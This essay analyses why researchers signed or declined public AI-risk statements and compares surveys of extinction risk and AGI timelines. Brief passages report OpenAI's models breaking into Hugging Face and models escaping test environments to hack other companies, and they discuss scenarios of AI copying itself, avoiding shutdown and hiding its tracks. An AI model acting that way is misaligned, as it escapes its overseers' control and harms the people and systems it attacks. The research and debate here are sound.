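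Ball also objected to the condition that the prohibition would last until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, because he couldn't see how the research needed to reach that agreement would go ahead. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed and imagined that the drafters had included the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

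This reflects a disagreement about what superintelligence would be. Ball thinks some form of it is very likely within 20 years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast. But a critical essay, *What if superintelligence is just weak*, attributes to him the view that it won't be powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. If it won't be, the unchecked global organisation is almost automatically the greater danger. Ball told Tegmark that they had an important disagreement about the nature of intelligence.

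When Ball signed the pacing statement nine months later, he was asking for work on the sort of mechanism he had said was missing. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he has in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "much faster than even today's". His stated positions are compatible, although his reasoning about the text may not have been the only influence on him. By then he had also joined OpenAI, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

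The heads of the leading companies are a separate case because they were certainly asked. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark writes that he personally invited every chief executive of a US frontier AI company to sign the superintelligence statement, and that none did. Their absence is therefore a refusal. Tegmark thinks the statement separates those who oppose a race to superintelligence from those who consider the race inevitable and want to win it. That may be right, but the explanation comes from the organiser rather than the executives, so it can't go in the table.

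### People who agreed and still declined

Some refusals don't fit any of the five classes. The writer Ishual and a co-author circulated a different statement, supporting a ban on superintelligence, among people who had worked on AI safety, mostly outside the frontier AI companies. Some who agreed with it still declined to sign. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* reports their reasons anonymously, so these accounts are less reliable than Aaronson's or Ball's.

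Several researchers objected to an ambiguous term or preferred their own wording. Others didn't consider themselves experts, thought policy was outside their field, or didn't want the exposure. Some wanted to save the safety community's "limited political capital", perhaps until after a catastrophe. Ishual and the co-author replied that silence also does harm, because it helps to convince the public that few experts are worried. They suggested that people who didn't want to stand out could promise to sign once a certain number of peers had. They conceded that people have a good reason not to sign if the text doesn't capture their views.

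One complaint was that the statement had no mechanism for lifting the ban. The Future of Life Institute's statement does have one, and that was the part Ball liked least. A drafter who adds such a clause to win over one group may lose people like Ball. One commenter under the post suggested asking researchers what they would sign before drafting a statement, and believed the Center for AI Safety had done something similar for the extinction statement.

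### The pacing statement

Altman's name was missing from the pacing statement when it came out, although OpenAI had endorsed it and, by his account, helped to word it. According to Axios, he called pacing AI as models become more capable "in everyone's interest". There is little sign here that he objected to the text. He may have thought the company's endorsement was enough, though Amodei signed a statement that Anthropic had also endorsed.

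An absence from this list could also be brief. The table of signers above has Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, as "not found" because he was not among the public names in the first-day copy. He had signed by the time Willison made his count on 2 August. Altman is not among the prominent names Willison picked out, but he could have signed by then or since.

Much of the public criticism came from people who weren't eligible to sign. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarised the early complaints as regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and an industry asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. Soares, at MIRI, thought the text was too weak. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but objected to its opening, which says that AI could help create a dramatically better future. He argued that engineers who disagreed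 about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing would not begin a joint statement by praising the commute. He wanted the text to ask for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but thought the organisers would have lost a lot of signatures by using the word "stop".

An eligible employee who read the statement and declined to sign it would be a better source on why researchers declined than any of these critics. These employees have little incentive to explain their refusal publicly, especially at Anthropic and OpenAI, where doing so means contradicting the company's position.

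Comments by people who signed show some of the likely objections. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become sprawling or excessive, The Decoder reports. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good, but he signed because he wants any slowdown planned before a crisis. Kautz had similar fears about the pause letter in 2023 and accused its signers of "playing with fire".

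## Do researchers disagree about how likely catastrophe is, or how soon?

Few of the people who signed or declined the statements have given a numerical estimate of the risk. Aaronson's 2 percent is an exception, but it comes second-hand. Surveys collect such estimates, including from researchers who have never signed a statement, though they have their own problems. They show that researchers disagree widely about both the probability of catastrophe and when advanced AI will arrive, and that the disagreement about timing mostly doesn't explain the disagreement about probability.

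### The AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers

The largest baseline is a survey that AI Impacts, a research project, ran in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had working email addresses for 18,459, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk.

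Nearly every participant answered a question about the long-run effect of human-level AI and one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

| What participants gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
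| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of participants gave at least a 10 percent chance.

The last row is odd because people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the narrower outcome can't be more likely. The groups are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

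People with less relevant training can be far more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. The median was 5 percent when the question asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but treating their 5 percent as a precise measurement would be unwise.

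Wording also had a large effect on dates. The researchers defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast put a 50 percent chance on this by 2047. For machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the date was 2116. The two dates are almost 70 years apart, though they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. The form of the answer mattered too. Participants who named a year for a given probability put the 50 percent point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away.

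AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions since 2016, so its surveys also show real changes of opinion. The 2047 date had been 2060 a year earlier. But when two surveys with different questions give dates a couple of decades apart, the phrasing could explain much of the gap.

### Did worried researchers reply more often?

Critics soon questioned whether the participants were typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist perspective. The 15 percent response rate leaves room for bias. If everyone who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, only about 6 percent of the researchers contacted would put it at 10 percent or more.

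That is an extreme assumption. If researchers who give at least 10 percent were instead twice as likely to reply as everyone else, an observed share of 41 percent would correspond to a true share of about 26 percent, which is much lower but still large.

Katja Grace, who leads the project, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on 31 October 2025. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Only 10.3 percent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community. Grace's best evidence is that participants who had thought about the subject only a little or very little also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment.

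This last result makes it hard to believe that enthusiasts for AI safety produced the median. It does less to rule out the opposite possibility, that researchers who consider such forecasts silly ignored the invitation. AI Impacts estimates that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, but that figure comes from a tiny informal poll.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared participants with non-participants. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025), they report that most groups responded at similar rates. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher risk estimates and earlier dates, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results slightly more alarming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*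 (2026) also warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in both 2016 and 2022, but Baobao Zhang and colleagues got 2 percent with a similar question. The typical researcher's estimate therefore seems to be a few percent, and the surveys don't show much more than that.

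*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth wave of AI Impacts' survey, run in 2024. Alexander cited this wave, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar. This is not necessarily an increase since 2023, when 51 percent had already given at least that chance on the question about losing control.

Opinion about how fast AI should develop may have changed more. In 2023, 35 percent of participants thought slower progress would be better for humanity's future and 38 percent preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

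### How the choice of respondents changes the answer

People who work on AI safety give far higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey. The median year for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033.

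The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers also cover the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that could end or disempower humanity. That probably explains only a small part of the difference. The difference presumably arises mainly because people who think the risk is 1 percent seldom choose to work on reducing it.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, got even higher numbers from an audience at Harvard that March. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed a survey before and after a short talk by Soares, a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Kestin and Soares used the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely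 unimpeded.

Before anyone had spoken, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the median among AI researchers. Afterwards it was between 60 and 80 percent. Only ten of the 89 people called themselves experts on the subject. The assumption about unimpeded companies will have raised the answers somewhat, and people who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already.

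Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the text of the extinction statement, and 93 percent did before the event. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70 percent of US voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed. The differences must therefore come from who answered, when, and in what setting. Someone could accurately report any of the three figures as support for the statement among the people who answered.

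### Do unworried researchers know less about AI safety?

Researchers may disagree because the unworried ones haven't come across the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The others were about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and the safety researchers at a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

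Field asked how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. For instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, the figure was 63 percent. (Field's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it.)

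Many respondents were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn from data, and 43 percent had at most heard the name. Some of their unfamiliarity with safety concepts may therefore reflect how specialised the field's vocabulary is. A researcher can also understand, without knowing the safety term for it, that a machine with a goal might resist being switched off.

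Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field describes two clusters of beliefs. People in the "controllable tool" cluster think future AIs won't have goals of their own, we can turn them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and favour more caution. They also know more of the safety concepts, and the least concerned respondents know the fewest.

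The clusters are patterns in the answers and don't show that respondents fall into two camps. Field links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, which is fairly weak, and a smooth range of opinion could produce the same links. Many respondents also hold views from both clusters. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

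The contrast between professions is even less certain. Safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 from academics and 3.57 from people in industry. But all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

Field writes that the gap in knowledge "appears to significantly influence risk assessment" and recommends teaching the basic concepts. But the survey can't show that knowledge causes concern. Worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers, who are both worried and well informed, would also produce a correlation even if reading had never changed anyone's mind.

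The 2023 AI Impacts data show a similar pattern. Participants who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 percent for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had thought little about them gave 5 percent. Grace and colleagues note that people may think about the topic because they are concerned. They also report a much bigger difference on the question about extremely bad outcomes, where 71 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second gave more than a 10 percent chance. This contradicts another of their tables, in which the median for both groups is 5 percent, so the smaller difference is safer to use.

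The Harvard event is a partial test of whether exposure changes opinions. Before the talk, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much people had heard about the arguments and how high they rated the risk. After the talk, 60 percent of those who had heard only a little raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

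So hearing the arguments can probably make newcomers more worried, at least briefly. The evidence is limited because the study had no comparison group, one of its two authors gave the talk, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with what they had just heard. The experts also didn't arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, as they should have if familiarity always increased concern. But everyone there had chosen to attend, which could hide a link between familiarity and concern that exists among researchers generally.

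Some of the best-known sceptics, such as LeCun and Narayanan, have debated the arguments for years and still reject them. Lack of familiarity may explain why some researchers have never considered the risk, but it can't explain the disagreement among those who have.

### Forecasts of AGI in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since summer 2025. Each month it surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting events.

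The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026 of when AGI will arrive. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of the tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. To avoid having to judge whether such a system exists, the Institute asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that it does. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

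The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel won't agree this century. With that chance included, the median expert would consider AGI more likely than not by roughly 2057. The safety leaders' median was 2033, even though their definition of AGI also covered physical jobs. However, they only had to say when such a system would be feasible, which could be years before it is on sale and most of a panel has accepted it as AGI. This difference must explain some of the gap, but it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

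Experts' views of AI's impact have changed only a little. The Institute asks panellists to place AI in 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

Experts also disagree a great deal. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, while another quarter gave no more than 30 percent. Each expert is very uncertain too. Across the panel's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to individual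 experts' uncertainty.

Recent progress has been closer to what people with shorter timelines predicted. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to think that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show who is right about extinction, since someone who predicts AI's capabilities well may still be bad at predicting its effects on people.

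The panel's first report also contained a mistake that matters for anyone quoting such forecasts. The Institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" progress best matched reality. The average answer was 23 percent, which the Institute reported as the probability of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the answers to that question don't give a probability. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everybody will and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. The Institute agreed and changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

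### An adversarial collaboration

The Institute had already looked for the source of the disagreement about risk by running an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree study their dispute together. The collaboration, published in 2024, brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

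At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1 percent. After the two groups had studied and discussed each other's arguments, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved, but its median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

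Participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer and how much it would change their view of the risk by 2100. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. Little of the disagreement was therefore about events they could identify that would happen this decade.

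They also largely agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But the sceptics expected AI to take longer to far surpass humans in everything that matters than the concerned participants did. They also thought killing everyone would remain difficult, and were more confident that society would respond in time.

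The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Part of the original gap was therefore about timing, on a scale of centuries. It isn't clear how large that part was, because the thousand-year question also covered outcomes much less severe than extinction.

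The study can't show how common these reasons are, since it included only 22 people, and the Institute chose them because they disagreed. The sceptics were also mostly forecasters, and AI researchers who think the risk is negligible may have different reasons. LeCun's objection to the pause letter, for example, seems to have been about what existing AI systems could do.

### How much of the disagreement about risk is about timing?

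The 2023 AI Impacts survey controls for some of the disagreement about timing. Its question about long-run effects told participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, so nobody could give a low answer just because they doubted it would be built. Even so, 42 percent gave less than a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, while one in ten gave at least 25 percent. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question lowered the mean only from 16.2 to 14.4 percent and left the median at 5 percent. Most of these researchers, unlike the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, do not seem to think the danger is more than a century away.

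Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Their AGI dates would account for about 6 percent of the variation in their risk estimates. Most of the leaders expected AGI in the 2030s, and the correlation could be stronger in a group whose dates differed more.

LEAP's experts do consider catastrophe more likely if AI progresses rapidly. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of this happening by 2100 as 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. In their written reasons, optimists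 and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

Suppose two researchers both accept the 2 and 10 percent figures and, for simplicity, consider only these two scenarios. If one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 90 percent, their overall estimates of the risk would be 2.8 and 9.2 percent, about six percentage points apart. In the main AI Impacts question about extinction, the middle half of the answers covered 19 points. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked about different outcomes, but even very strong disagreement about timing would leave most of that spread unexplained.

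The interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) give a somewhat different impression. Of the 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about timelines and about how to govern the technology, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier AI companies. Timing may be a larger part of the dispute for this risk. But researchers can call a risk severe without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, so the 20 could still disagree about that as much as everyone else.

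Timing probably accounts for well under half of the disagreement about risk. Most of the disagreement is about whether highly capable AI would pursue harmful goals, whether people could stop it, and whether any resulting disaster would be permanent. A researcher who moved their AGI forecast from 2050 to 2033 would have good reason to become more worried, but could still be far from the safety leaders' estimate of 25 percent.

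None of these surveys appears to link people's answers to the statements they signed. The Harvard study comes closest, since it asked people whether they agreed with the extinction statement, but agreeing in an anonymous poll is much easier than signing in public. Some signers took part in the AI Impacts survey, where Grace and colleagues thank participants who agreed to be named, including Bengio, Hendrycks and Peter Stone. Anyone could compare those names with the lists of signatories, but the published answers are anonymous, so the comparison would not show whether signers gave higher probabilities than other participants. A future survey could find out by adding one question about which statements people have signed.

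## How much does the wording decide who signs?

In the surveys, rephrasing a question moved researchers' forecasts by decades. A public statement is like a survey question that people can answer only with yes or with silence, so its wording could easily matter as much. The table shows which of four texts the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, since their choices are well documented.

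| Text | Length | Key word | When action would start | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Several hundred words | "Pause" | Immediately | None signed |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | 22 words | "Extinction" | No specific action requested | All three signed |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | About 30 words | "Prohibition" | Immediately, until two conditions are met | None signed |
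| Pacing statement (July 2026) | About 160 words | "Pace" | Preparation now, a slowdown only if needed | Only Amodei on the first day |

The two texts that none of the three executives signed both demand that companies stop something at once. Length doesn't explain the pattern, since the extinction and superintelligence statements are each one short sentence and all three signed only the first. Frightening language didn't put them off either, because "extinction" is the most alarming word in the table.

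The organisers of the pacing statement avoided such a demand. Mowshowitz points out that they separated preparing for an intervention from calling for one now, and chose the word "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". This won over at least one opponent of stopping, the OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, who called the statement the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because it asks the government for something the companies can't do on their own.

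But this comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, because almost everything else changed too. The main problem is that the Future of Life Institute organised both of the texts that demanded a halt, so the table would look the same whether executives distrusted the institute or disliked pauses. Yann LeCun's record suggests that the organiser isn't the whole explanation, since he agreed to the institute's Asilomar Principles in 2017 but refused its pause letter in 2023. However, AI changed a great deal in those six years.

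The pacing statement was also open only to employees of frontier AI companies, and it came out days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz says that before the breach, he would have called it premature to force the companies to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe problems with its models. Someone who reacted like this might sign a text in August that they had refused in June.

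A proper test would show randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of a statement on the same day, one with "pause" and another with "pace", and ask whether they would sign. AI Impacts randomised the wording of its extinction questions in this way. Organisers of statements have little reason to do this, because they want as many names as possible on a single text.

### What an extra clause costs

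Suppose a text has five clauses, each acceptable to 80 percent of the people asked, and a person signs only if all five are acceptable. If a person's view of one clause doesn't predict their views of the others, about 33 percent will sign (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the other two thirds will reject at least one clause.

By this arithmetic, the longest texts should have hardly any signers. Each of the 23 Asilomar Principles had the support of at least 90 percent of participants, but if their views on each principle had been independent, as few as 9 percent would have accepted all 23. If each of the 33 clauses of the Pro-Human AI Declaration had 80 percent support, fewer than one person in a thousand would accept them all. Both texts have many signers, so these estimates must be too low.

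If people accept each of a statement's five clauses with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others, 33 percent accept all five. The share who sign can be higher for two reasons. First, opinions are correlated. Suppose 60 percent of people are sympathetic to the cause and accept any given clause with a probability of 95 percent, while the other 40 percent accept it with a probability of 57.5 percent. The average is still 80 percent for each clause, but 49 percent of people accept all five. Second, people sign texts they partly reject, as Moshe Vardi did with the pause letter. If everyone will tolerate one clause they dislike, 74 percent sign even when the clauses are independent.

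| Invented assumptions about five clauses, each acceptable to 80% | Share who sign |
|---|---|
| Independent clauses, and signers must accept all five | 33% |
| Correlated clauses, as in the example, and signers must accept all five | 49% |
| Independent clauses, and signers tolerate one they reject | 74% |
| The same people accept every clause | 80% |

In the correlated example, adding clauses also makes each signature more informative. With one clause, 80 percent of people would sign, and 71 percent of the signers would be sympathetic to the cause. With five clauses, only 49 percent would sign, but 95 percent of them would be sympathetic. A text as short as the extinction statement attracts more signers, but each signature is weaker evidence of sympathy.

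This calculation doesn't account for clauses that attract signers. The pacing statement opens with the hope that AI could help create a dramatically better future, and its main claim about slowing down is only that society "may need the option". These phrases commit a signer to very little, and they may reassure people who don't want to join a campaign against AI. Mowshowitz thinks another phrase, about building on existing work to monitor new models, was a pitch to the White House.

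### The dispute over "emerging risks"

Nate Soares of MIRI objected to this sort of reassurance in July 2026. He critiqued the pacing statement clause by clause, and Mowshowitz reprinted the critique with his own replies. Soares liked the warning that AI may develop beyond our ability to understand or control it, and the admission that society may need to buy time. But he disliked the purpose the statement gives for that time, which is to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight".

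Soares thought "address emerging risks" was "doing double duty". Readers would take it to mean a problem that already exists, such as models that sometimes break out of their test environments and hack other companies, while signers would mean the far worse problem of AIs that hide their tracks, copy themselves and eventually build enough factories and data centres to crowd humanity out. He called the phrase "mealy-mouthed" to the extent that it blurs the two. "Security measures" and "oversight" bothered him because they suggest that ordinary precautions could deal with the problem. He thinks human security measures will be futile once AI is improving itself in earnest.

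Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and supported the ambiguity. He thought the organisers had made the best available trade-off, because any more explicit text would have lost signers. By not spelling out the full danger, they let people sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks". A commenter under his post who sometimes speaks to policymakers said that credible public signals like this one are very useful because they give officials cover to take a wider range of actions. Another commenter doubted that the statement would change US policy at all, and compared it to a letter physicists signed against nuclear weapons.

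If Mowshowitz is right about how the ambiguity worked, the consensus is real but covers fairly little. More than a thousand employees agree that the world should have some way to slow AI development together. Even that may go a little further than John Schulman wanted. He signed a request to the US government, but The Decoder reports that he would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

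Mowshowitz also writes that the letter shows "unmistakably" that many employees expect AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might happen. But if the wording let people sign without holding a particular view of the risks, their signatures can't show that they hold one. Some of the signers' public comments do provide evidence that they are terrified, but only 7 of the 70 on the first day gave survival or permanent loss of control as the main reason for signing.

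If Soares is right, the consensus is larger than it looks, because signers privately agree that AI might replace humanity and the wording hides this. Readers would then underestimate how frightened the signers are. But the signers' comments suggest that their views vary. Soares's description fits Leo Gao, who writes about survival, and perhaps Micah Carroll, who thinks an indefinite ban on AI development may be necessary. It doesn't fit Jeremy Hadfield, who doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet.

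Soares is more convincing about readers than about signers. A politician who reads "emerging risks" cannot tell whether it means hacking or the end of humanity. The organisers could find out what the signers meant by confidentially asking them to choose between two paraphrases. If nine in ten chose the drastic one, Soares would be right that the wording hides a shared fear. If the answers were evenly split, two groups with different beliefs would have signed the same phrase.

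### The MisAnthropic Statement

An even more mixed group signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety led it, as it had led the extinction statement. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, and Hiscott and Hendrycks reported more than 1,000 on 24 November.

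The statement is three sentences long. In the first, the signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, while it "races to build it first". In the second, they accuse the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its reckless attempt to amass power.

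Some of these charges are easier to support than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) sets out much of the evidence. Dario Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Yet Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that its model Claude writes over 90 percent of its own code. It added that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI.

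Anthropic's own publications therefore support most of the first charge, and the dispute is over whether it is reckless to issue such warnings and build the technology anyway. A company could do both without contradicting itself if it believed that less careful competitors would otherwise build it first. The weakening of the safety pledges is also documented, though "quietly" seems unfair, since CNN covered the change that same month. "Self-serving" is a claim about motive, which is much harder to prove.

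In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, Anthropic defended itself by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Critics accuse Anthropic of weakening that policy. Ten days later, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of building AI systems "that put safety and humans at the center". Neither defence answers the charges one by one.

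The signers hold very different views of AI risk. Soares, who signed, says experts are divided between those who see a 2 to 20 percent chance that AI will destroy civilisation and those who put it at 90 percent or more. He is almost certainly in the second group, given the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The first name on the list is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and one of the best-known critics of such fears. Less than two months before the statement came out, Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, wrote that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", beginning with the AI that consumes our bodies to make paperclips. He mainly argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing until a machine knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world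 only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that there is no compelling reason to expect the trend to stop just short of human level.

Pinker signed without changing his mind. Five days after the statement, he made fun of a forecast in which AI exterminates humanity in 2030 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay whose subtitle distinguishes AI safety from "AI doom". Four days later he was the guest on a podcast episode called *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

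Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the name Beff Jezos. Constantin explains that accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible. That preference doesn't reveal Verdon's p(doom), but it would be strange to want AI as soon as possible while expecting it to kill everyone.

Soares, Pinker and Verdon could sign the same text partly because its first sentence attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic. Signers who believe the warning can condemn the company for ignoring it, and those who think the warning is overblown can still condemn the company for hypocrisy. An accelerationist might care more about the charge of self-serving regulation, which could hold back Anthropic's competitors. Pinker's and Verdon's actual reasons may be different, but none of these readings requires a high p(doom). The pacing statement also attributes a claim to AI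 companies, saying that leading companies "believe" they could be close to automating AI research.

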